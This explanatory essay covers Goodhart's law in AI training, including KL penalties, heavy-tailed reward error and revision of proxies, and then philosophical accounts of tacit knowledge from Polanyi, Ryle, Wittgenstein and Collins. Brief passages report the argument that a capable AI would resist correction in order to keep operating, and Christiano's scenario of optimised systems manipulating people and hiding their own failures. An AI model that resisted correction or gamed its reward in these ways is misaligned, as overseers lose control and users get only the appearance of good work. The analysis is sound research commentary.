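El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the proxy's error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, in which optimising the proxy remains useful.

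Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this idea to a common safeguard. Developers often reduce a model's reward in proportion to how far it has moved from a trusted starting model, so that training maximises

average proxy reward − β · KL divergence

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the model will stay close to familiar answers, for which the reward model is fairly accurate.

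A penalty on KL divergence can fail if the reward model's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a model answers as it always has, except that once in 100,000 answers it gives one that the reward model mistakenly scores at a million points. The average reward goes up by 10. If the starting model's chance of scoring above t has a heavy tail, falling as 1/t³, the change adds only about 0.0003 to the KL divergence. The penalty is tiny, and users gain nothing because almost every answer is the same as before. If the chance has a light tail, falling as e^(−t), the same change adds about 10, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no real improvement.

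When the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, however, they found that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided that value has no upper bound. Independence is essential. Suppose a reader marks very good and very bad stories perfectly but marks middling ones erratically. The reader's errors are light-tailed and cancel out on average, but they depend on the story's quality. If the reader is erratic enough, the highest marks will go to middling stories marked too high by chance, and an editor who selects ever more strictly by those marks will end up with average work.

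The researchers also tested two publicly available reward models on tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with extremely high scores and found none high enough to defeat the penalty, but they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

They then had to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues had observed, because light-tailed, independent error should not produce it. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors were not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model may also have features people dislike. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

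### Is a gap unavoidable?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI can never close the gap between what they intend and what they get. Even if the objective were perfect, training would miss it for three reasons. A model of finite size cannot represent every possible behaviour, the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will encounter, and training stops before it finds the best available model. The objective is also imperfect, because human preferences are vague, depend on context, differ between people and are often inconsistent even within one person.

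Maier and colleagues draw on the work on tails to argue that developers cannot tell in advance whether further optimisation will do harm. The answer depends on how the gap between proxy and goal behaves at its extremes, and developers cannot work that out without a mathematical description of the goal, which they lack. Maier and colleagues consider serious harm a plausible default, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that its objective does not constrain. They also expect a capable system to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any objective. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation in a principled way, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the model.

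The argument that some gap will always exist is convincing, but the argument that this gap will cause serious harm is weaker. Not knowing the shape of an error's tail is not evidence that the tail is heavy, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors. The proposed limit also does not avoid the problem it is meant to solve, because if nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, nobody can tell whether a given limit falls before it. Developers can still watch for signs of decline during training, but this requires people or tests that can recognise them.

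### Teachers, peas and vases

Economists encountered the problem much earlier, with human workers. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good, objective measure of output. In one of their examples, a school can easily measure pupils' test scores, but it is much harder to tell whether they are learning to solve problems creatively. If the school pays for test scores, a teacher earns less by spending time on creative work, and so shifts time to test preparation. The school may do better to pay a flat salary. The teacher's limited hours correspond to the 12 units of effort in the story.

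Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it can be better to reward an AI system weakly, or not at all, for a measurable task if another important task has no good measure. Engineers may have to reward a self-driving car less for speed than they could, so that the less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers still has an effect. The comparison with teachers is limited, because a flat salary works only if teachers do some unmeasured work anyway, out of habit, pride or concern for their pupils. A system trained only by reward has no such motives unless earlier training has supplied something similar.

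Their main comparison is with contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible circumstance, and economists have long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible. People cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court cannot verify some of the facts that matter. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out exceptions the parties probably intended. The buyer would not have to pay for rotten peas, and the seller would not have to deliver if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

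Incomplete contracts work because much of the agreement lies outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker knows that breaking one could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over.

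A list of such norms would not be enough, because norms vary with circumstances. If the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, perhaps nobody will care about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred. The proposal is therefore to build systems that can work out what a community would expect in a new situation, much as the worker does. A language model trained on a lot of human writing has already been trained on many examples of such expectations, but this helps only if its training also rewards acting on them.

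### A society steered by what it can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument from single systems to whole societies in *What failure looks like* (2019). The essay contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. Someone can persuade Bob by trying many approaches and keeping those that work. It is harder to help him decide well this way, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice was good. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a government can raise reported satisfaction more easily than it can help people live well.

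Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this preference, because it can try far more strategies than people can. Companies would pursue profit at first by serving customers, and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. For a while, people would notice such problems and fix the measures. As the systems became more complicated, finding fixes would also require machine trial and error, guided by another measurable objective. There might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time.

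That early prosperity resembles the first stage of the story example, when spare effort lets the proxy and the true value rise together. The scenario is a forecast without data, and it assumes that people's ability to understand these systems will fall behind the systems' ability to exploit measures. AI could also improve measurement, for example by finding unreported crimes, and this would weaken the forecast if people could check its work.

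### Replies, and what they assume

The simplest response is to stop early. In the story example, a search that stopped at (4, 4, 4) would get the full value of 6.00. But the proxy is still rising there, so its score doesn't show that the true value has peaked. Stopping at the right moment requires a second source of information, such as an editor who reads some of the drafts for voice. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had the gold judge. Without such a source, developers can err on the side of stopping too soon and accept losing some real improvement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several studies of limiting optimisation power for this purpose.

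Penalising distance from a trusted starting point assumes that the starting point is good and that the measure of distance reflects the changes people care about. The heavy-tail result shows how the second assumption can fail. In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than stopping early, although the researchers suspected other training settings might change this.

A stricter version keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a suitable proxy is then accurate for every state the robot can reach. With voice fixed at 4, the search ends at (4, 4, 4). But if the first draft had only 1 unit of voice, the search would end at (5.5, 5.5, 1), with a value of 5.69. The robot also has to know which attributes to keep fixed, and a person who could list them all could probably have put them in the proxy.

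A third approach is to build a system that is uncertain about its objective and treats human reactions as evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that such a system may value correction because it improves the system's estimate of the objective. This assumes that people's reactions are informative and that the true goal is among the possibilities the system considers. A writing assistant that is unsure only how to balance clarity against accuracy will learn the balance from an editor's comments, and may then stop asking for feedback without ever having considered voice.

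People can also revise the proxy as the work goes on. At (5, 5, 2), a little extra effort adds more value through voice than through clarity or accuracy. An editor who notices this can hold accuracy at 5 and ask for clarity and voice instead. The search then moves to (3.5, 5, 3.5), and the true value rises from 5.89 to 5.98. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeating such revisions leads to the best possible state when each one trades the most valuable attribute at the margin against the least valuable and holds the others fixed. Without any limit on how the robot behaves between revisions, the only safe choice in their model is to switch it off immediately.

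Revising a reward model means collecting fresh human judgements and retraining it. Gao and colleagues estimated that k evenly spaced rounds of this would add β · d · log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same. They expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too frequent. Retraining also would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

Revision also has to keep up with people who adapt to the measure, like the cobra breeders, and with the system itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees require the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and to leave them free to change its instructions. They also require someone to recognise which attribute has become scarce. The editor has to notice that the drafts are losing their voice before asking for more of it.

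## Tacit knowledge: why a skill may not reduce to stated rules

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in what they do and judge but have not stated, or cannot fully state. An editor, for example, may notice that a draft has lost its voice and still be unable to say what gave it away. Perhaps the editor has never tried to work out the criterion and could do so by spending a week taking notes on drafts, or perhaps no amount of study would be enough.

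Three arguments from twentieth-century philosophy bear on the difference between a skill that has not been written down as rules and one that cannot be. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, argued that skilled people rely on things they cannot put into words. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, argued that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts about it. Ludwig Wittgenstein, as the American philosopher Saul Kripke read him, questioned whether any rule, however carefully stated, determines by itself how it should be applied.

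### Polanyi on clues and wholes

A cyclist stays upright through a complex pattern of small muscular acts. Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing* that the cyclist may have no idea what these acts are, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle perfectly well. He concludes that because the cyclist performs the acts correctly, the cyclist knows them but cannot say what they are.

Recognising a face is similar. Most people can pick out a friend at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of strangers. Witnesses could assemble a likeness from a British police file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi also recalls the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, who hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking.

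Polanyi explained these cases by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A person who recognises a friend has *focal awareness* of the face, which is the object of attention. They have only *subsidiary awareness* of the hairline, the nose and the way the mouth moves, relying on them as clues without attending to them. Polanyi described this as attending from the clues to the whole. Someone using a stick to feel their way in the dark at first notices only jerks against the palm. With practice, the jerks become clues, and the person feels the tip of the stick touching the kerb.

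Subsidiary awareness can be conscious. A downhill skier is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body, but could not state the principles that keep a skier upright. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) suggests looking at your finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper while moving the finger towards your eye. The finger seems to swell because the paper hides the surroundings, which normally help keep its apparent size constant even though you pay them no attention.

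Polanyi cited experimental support from the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. The psychologist Eriksen disputed the finding for several years before accepting it in 1960.

### Unstated, or impossible to state?

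Polanyi's examples support a weaker claim and a stronger one. The weaker claim is that people have knowledge they have not stated. This is hard to deny, and it allows that someone could state the knowledge later. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill and so help in training. He also noted that the clues in experiments like the one with syllables were easy to observe once someone had pointed them out, and that some people then avoided the shocks deliberately. The chemical plant operators who noticed trouble by its smell had knowledge of this sort.

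The stronger claim is that stating the knowledge would destroy it or fail to convey it. Polanyi's main example of destruction is a pianist who concentrates on their own fingers and can no longer play. Similarly, a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball, and the meaning of "table" fades for anyone who repeats the word twenty times while attending to its sound.

These examples show that a performer cannot attend to everything during the performance, but a true description of the skill may still exist. A teacher can film the pianist's hands and write down what the fingers do, and the pianist can read the description after the performance without harming their playing. Polanyi held that the loss of meaning is rarely complete, and that taking a whole apart can deepen a person's understanding of it if they then put it back together.

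*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a computer memory in which making the records explicit erases a ranking of the paths through them. The ranking emerges when the memory tolerates collisions between stored addresses. Repairing every collision lets a user trace each record exactly, but no path then ranks above another. The general law that governs the ranking can still be stated. The device shows that such a trade-off is possible, but because it was built to have this structure, it is not evidence that a pianist's skill involves the same trade-off.

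Polanyi's case that statements fail to convey a skill is better. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve whose radius r depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance a:

r ∝ v² / a

To stay balanced, a cyclist must steer a curve four times as wide at twice the speed, and half as wide at twice the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they still have to practise recognising them at the bedside. However many instructions a teacher gives, the pupil must still discover the knack of carrying them out together. Polanyi wrote that a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell. He concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", since even a formula is useless until somebody understands and applies it.

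Failing to convey a skill is different, though, from failing to describe good performance. The balance formula is useless to a learner wobbling down the road. But someone who measures the speed, angle and radius from a film can use it to check whether the rider steered correctly. A written objective needs only this second use, and nobody expects the payroll tests to teach programming. Whether anyone could find a comparable formula for the voice of a story is a separate question, which cycling cannot settle. (The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into kinds according to what prevents people from stating it.)

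### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) argued from logic rather than perception against the view that people act intelligently only when they first consult some truth or instruction. *Knowing that* is knowledge of truths, such as the fact that bishops move diagonally. *Knowing how* is the skill a good chess player shows by playing well. Ryle used the term *intellectualists* for people who try to reduce *knowing how* to *knowing that*.

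Suppose a clever chess player gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim that comes to mind. The opponent memorises them all and may still play stupidly. The opponent may fail to think of the right maxim when it is needed, to see that it fits the position, or to work out how to apply it. More maxims about when to use the earlier ones will not help, because the opponent has to apply those too.

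The general argument is a regress:

1. Suppose that a person acts intelligently only by first considering an instruction for the act, and doing so intelligently.
2. Considering an instruction is itself an act that a person can do well or badly, for example by choosing an irrelevant maxim.
3. By step 1, the person must therefore first consider another instruction, about how to choose and use the original one.
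4. The same is true of considering that instruction, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before starting, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Ryle compared the supposition to an economy in which people can get money only by borrowing it. If nobody had any to begin with, nobody could lend.

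Ryle used a puzzle from Lewis Carroll to show that reasoning runs into the same difficulty. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further statement: if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still cannot see it. The teacher could go on adding statements forever without success, because the pupil already has all the information but lacks the ability to move from one statement to the next. Ryle also did not think it helped to credit skilled people with "implicit" knowledge of the rules, since a fool might have the same knowledge and not use it.

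Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he named Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking as writers who had extracted such principles. Their books are useful to beginners, but people had to fish and cook well before anyone could write them: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." Ryle also wrote that experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. The two claims are consistent if he meant that experts cannot give someone the ability by stating the principles. For example, a reader who knows Mrs Beeton's recipe for a sauce by heart may still burn it.

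Intellectualists usually reject step 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of a person who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. The person uses the knowledge that this opens the door without stopping to consider that fact. If knowledge of a fact can guide action directly, the regress never starts, and knowing how could still be a kind of knowing that.

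Ryle's defenders have revised his regress argument so that it does not require a prior act of considering. People can apply the relevant knowledge well or badly even without thinking, and applying it well seems to take know-how. Intellectualists reply that a good choice may be evidence of know-how without being guided by it, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without being guided by it. They add that if using a fact always required a further skill, using a skill might require one too, and Ryle's own view would then lead to a regress.

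These replies concern what goes on in the mind of someone who already has the skill, so they do not support the idea that written instructions can replace skill altogether. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, illustrates the limits of written instructions with a manual whose reader must already know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill required instructions, the reader would need instructions for applying the manual, and then instructions for applying those.

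### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001, starting from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers a question, perhaps that the station kiosk sells them. By analogy, if Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle, she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could ride one. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their full analysis, which sets two conditions:

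- There is some way of riding a bicycle that Hannah knows to be a way for her to ride one.
- Hannah thinks of this fact under a *practical mode of presentation*.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A passenger may know that the 9.15 goes to Leeds without knowing that *this* train does, although it is the same train. Stanley and Williamson needed the second condition because the first is too easy to meet. Rusu (2025), in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, observes that a person can know that they should kick the ball in a certain way without knowing how to score. Similarly, a swimming instructor might point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows this fact but still can't swim. On Stanley and Williamson's view, the beginner knows it only from watching, whereas a swimmer knows the same fact practically.

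Most critics have criticised this condition. One worry is that it is circular. If thinking of swimming "practically" just means thinking of it as someone who knows how to swim does, the analysis assumes what it set out to explain. In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) argues that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argues that these modes cannot adequately deal with cases like the beginner's.

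Stanley later tried to do without them. On his account, the beginner may have learned only how they could swim after training, whereas knowing how to swim means knowing how one could swim in one's present physical state. Glick has a counterexample to this too. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

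Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, argues that practical modes of presentation also bring back the regress. If people can grasp a fact under the right mode or the wrong one, we still have to explain how they manage to grasp it under the right one, which is the kind of success Ryle wanted explained.

Carlotta Pavese gives the most definite account of what a practical mode might be by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, a person thinks of a task practically by breaking it into steps they can already perform. This makes the idea much less obscure, because it explains one ability in terms of simpler ones. But the simplest steps still rest on abilities, so Ryle might think Pavese has granted most of his point.

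Equating know-how with ability does not work either. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he cannot stand the way she absent-mindedly taps the cigarette packet whenever she smokes. Susie can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him, because she is wrong about what annoys him.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, practical knowledge does not become statable in any useful sense. Hannah can put what she knows into words by saying "This is a way to ride a bicycle" as she rides past. A listener who believes her learns the fact but does not acquire the practical way of thinking about it. Stanley's *Know How* (2011) attributes the apparent paradox to the false assumption that knowing a fact is purely contemplative, when it can be directly involved in action. But broadening what counts as knowing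 a fact does not reduce the practice the listener needs. Pavese's account does suggest that words are enough when they break a task into steps the reader can already perform. For example, "Fold in the egg whites" is a complete instruction only for a cook who already knows how to fold.

### Plus and quus

The arguments so far have been about what a person needs in order to use a stated rule, on the assumption that the rule has a definite content. A paradox in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) threatens this assumption: "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people can interpret a rule so that any course of action agrees with it. Kripke developed the paradox in 1982 with an example from arithmetic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains in detail.

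Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic objects that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. Perhaps she has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both rules. For example, plus and quus both give 22 for 12 and 10. The sceptic doesn't dispute her arithmetic or her memory, and admits that the suggestion is wild. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. That fact has to rule out quus and explain why she ought to answer 125.

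She might reply that she learned a general instruction, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out one group of objects, then the other, then all of them together. The sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant a procedure that matches counting for every collection she has met so far and gives 5 for larger ones. If she explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those as well. No finite set of examples or instructions seems to determine how she should go on.

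A thoroughgoing sceptic accepts that no fact about her settles what she meant. The argument works for any word, so there is "no such thing as meaning anything by any word". That is very hard to believe, and a sceptic who believed it could hardly claim to have meant anything by the argument. Kripke found the conclusion intolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out that he was presenting the problem as Wittgenstein's text had struck him, without endorsing it.

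The communal answer, which Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, describes what speakers do instead of citing a fact about the individual. Speakers are entitled to say that a newcomer means plus by "plus" once the newcomer's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. If the newcomer answers 5, they will correct the mistake or conclude that the newcomer means something else. Teachers do behave like this, but Wright (1984) argues that where objective meaning is concerned, the community is in no better position than a lone speaker. The community has also done only a finite number of sums, and agreement about those does not settle the next one either.

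Others answer that the woman's dispositions settle which rule she is following. Even before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was disposed to say 125. But her dispositions do not match addition exactly. She has none for numbers too long to read in a lifetime, although they too have a sum. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, the theory seems to imply that she is correctly following some other rule. And a disposition determines what she will say, which may not be what she ought to say. A defender can appeal to what she would say with unlimited time and no slips, but nobody can identify a slip without first deciding which rule she is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* also discusses non-reductionists, who hold that the fact that she means plus by "+" is basic and needs no explanation in other terms.

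### What this means for written objectives

Ryle's argument applies most directly to using a written objective. Suppose a magazine asks its first readers to prefer stories with a consistent voice. Each reader must decide whether a sudden change of tone is a lapse or a deliberate effect. The magazine can add a note explaining the difference, but readers must interpret the note too, and eventually the magazine has to rely on people who can tell. This regress does not show that the magazine's list of criteria is incomplete. A verifier avoids the regress because a computer runs the payroll tests without interpreting them, though somebody first had to judge that they were the right tests.

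Polanyi's argument is about where such a list comes from. If people can be entirely wrong about how they do something well, an editor's account of what makes a good story deserves some suspicion. The editor's decisions about particular stories are better evidence, and someone else may be able to work out from them some of the clues the editor relies on, as motion studies do for physical skills. Polanyi thought that such studies would always be incomplete, but largely because a learner still has to coordinate the pieces. That reason may matter less for someone who only scores finished stories and does not have to write one. A magazine could find out how much of the editor's judgement a particular list captures by having other readers apply it and comparing their verdicts with the editor's.

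The rule-following problem is the most general, so it is the least informative about stories in particular. It affects the word "plus" in the payroll tests as much as the phrase "worth reading", so it cannot explain why one goal is harder to specify than the other. Despite quus, programmers agree about addition much more than readers agree about voice.

Whatever the right answer to the sceptic is, a finite set of cases always fits more than one rule, and the rules may diverge on the first new case. At Leveson's chemical reactor, a test case on which the two readings of "controlled variables" differed would have revealed the problem, just as a single sum with a number above 56 separates plus from quus. But somebody has to think of the second reading before they can choose such a case.

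## Kinds of tacit knowledge, and whether machines can acquire them

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins, a British sociologist who has studied scientists at work since about 1970, sorts tacit knowledge by the reason nobody has put it into words. For example, a cook may keep a recipe secret, a cyclist may not know how they balance, and a visitor to a foreign country may stand too close to people without realising it.

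*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they want to keep it secret, explaining it takes effort, or they don't realise someone else needs it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, like the sense of how close to stand to other people.

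Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says that people could in principle make relational and somatic tacit knowledge explicit. A human can't ride a bicycle by following Polanyi's formula for balance, but a robot with faster reactions might. Skilled typists slow down when they think about the rules for finding the keys, but Collins attributes this to human bodies rather than to typing itself. He says that collective tacit knowledge can't be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", because nobody has a scientific explanation of how social life works. Most skills combine all three kinds. A martial artist needs a trained body, for example, but only the community's standards rule out winning by hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat.

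*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks rather than knowledge. A typist's skill remains just as tacit for the typist after an engineer builds a typing machine. This is a fair criticism of a theory of knowledge, but it matters less for writing down a goal, which only requires describing the task.

### Building a laser from the literature

Collins based the classification partly on *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), his study of how physicists learned to build a new laser. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, after keeping it classified for two years. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later those of the five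 North American laboratories that had helped to pass on the technique. The laser suited such a study because success was obvious, as a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable. Those who succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had already built one. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers, four of which involved a person moving for an extended period. Almost all grew out of earlier dealings or personal acquaintance, and only one began with a letter to a stranger. People twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a working laser, and both attempts failed.

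Contact did not guarantee success either. Many laboratories failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone again. One group outside the original seven built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains one common cause of failure. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor connected to its top electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser would not fire. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode, and so get a short lead without necessarily knowing that it mattered.

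The written instructions could also imply that more precision was needed than the laser required. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third filed the shapes roughly from templates and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Secrecy added to the difficulty, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

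All of these obstacles were relational. Once physicists understood the role of inductance, they could write it down. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions whether the early builders had any knowledge of the lead, since they were only copying a design that happened to have a short one. If so, the copied apparatus met a requirement nobody knew about, and asking the experts would not have revealed it.

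Seven laboratories are a small sample, and contact cannot be strictly necessary, because the Canadians built the first laser without anyone to copy. But the pattern also appears outside laser-building. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, a measure of how slowly its vibrations die away. Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat them, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

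### What the bread machine copied

In their 1995 book *The Knowledge-Creating Company*, the Japanese management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi took a more optimistic view, concluding that a team of engineers had converted a baker's tacit knowledge into an explicit specification. As strategy+business retells the story, the engineers, who worked at the Matsushita Electric Industrial Company, were developing a home bread-making machine, but none of their prototypes produced dough with the right texture. Several of them apprenticed themselves to a master baker and noticed that the baker twisted the dough in a particular way. They then designed the machine to reproduce the effect.

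Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what people did in each case. They used a distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions, which Collins had developed with the philosopher Martin Kusch in 1998. People perform a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a military salute or, in DevelopSense's example, a golf swing, with much the same movements each time. The movements in a *polimorphic* action have to change with the social context. A greeting may be a nod, a handshake or a hug, and someone who greeted everyone identically would seem to be joking, hostile or mad. A machine can mimic a mimeomorphic action by copying the movements, but it needs some grasp of the situation to perform a polimorphic one.

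By this standard, the bread machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. Collins and Ribeiro attribute the rest of its success to the people around it, who do things the master baker never needed others to do. They call the machine a "social prosthesis", which works because people have rearranged the world to suit it. The baker also judges how far a loaf may depart from the ideal, and Collins classes this judgement as collective knowledge because it depends on what people will accept as good bread.

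The two sides disagree more about what "the baker's knowledge" includes than about the machine. The engineers discovered a requirement that nobody had given them, and the machine met it. That was enough for a customer who wanted fresh bread in the morning, but a bakery would need more than that to decide what to bake when its customers' tastes changed.

### Experts who could not supply the rules

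The engineers had extracted one useful rule from one craftsman. Much early work in AI assumed that people could eventually do the same for expertise in general. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this effort would fail, because skilled performance depends on a body and on familiarity with particular situations. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later used the example of driving. A learner may change gear at a speed given by the instructor, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the hill and the traffic without consulting a rule, and would drive worse if they went back to one.

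In the 1980s, *expert systems* tested this argument. These programs applied IF–THEN rules gathered largely from interviews with specialists. According to Cheng (2026), *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, they worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has called the episode "Polanyi's Revenge".

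The failure supports Dreyfus's claim that experts cannot supply a complete set of rules, but it does not show that a machine must work as an expert does. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used explicit rules to score positions, and it did not need a grandmaster's intuition because it could search far more positions than any grandmaster could.

The labour economist David Autor applied the same idea to employment in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). If programmers can automate only tasks whose rules someone can state, computers will replace bookkeepers and assembly workers before they replace managers or cleaners. Managers need judgement and persuasion, and cleaners need to adapt to each new room, so both jobs are hard to put into rules despite the difference in pay. Autor used this to help explain why employment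 had grown at the top and bottom of the pay scale while shrinking in the middle. He also argued that automating some of a worker's tasks can make the remaining tasks more valuable.

Autor described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgement, or they can have it learn from examples. Warehouses use the first method when they lay out their floors for robots, and Collins and Ribeiro say people did the same for the bread machine. Autor had doubts about the second method in 2014, partly because a program might learn what chairs look like without learning that they are for sitting on.

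### Learning what nobody wrote down

A programmer who cannot spell out a skill can instead write a procedure for learning it and supply examples or a score. The resulting system may then have a skill that neither the programmer nor the expert could describe. A machine may therefore be able to learn a goal that people cannot state. The argument that tacit knowledge limits machines leaves out this possibility, because it depends on the unstated premise that a machine can do only what a programmer can spell out.

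The best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Strong players often cannot fully explain why a position looks good. One of AlphaGo's neural networks suggested moves, another estimated which side was winning, and the program used both to search several moves ahead. Both networks drew on games between human experts and on games the program played against itself. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from playing against itself and beat that version 100–0, so it had not simply absorbed the intuition of human players.

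AlphaGo also bears on an older dispute between Polanyi and Simon, which Chuma and colleagues recount. Polanyi started from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*: someone who knows the answer has no reason to look for it, and someone who doesn't would not recognise it. He concluded that discoverers must have tacit foreknowledge of what they are looking for. Simon replied in 1976 that a search needs only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognise a solution. For example, mathematicians can say what would settle Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without having settled it. Simon also thought that the search would be guided by rules of thumb that people could state. Chuma and colleagues conclude that AlphaGo and its successors support Simon about the test but not about the rules of thumb, because learned valuations that nobody can put into words guide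 their search.

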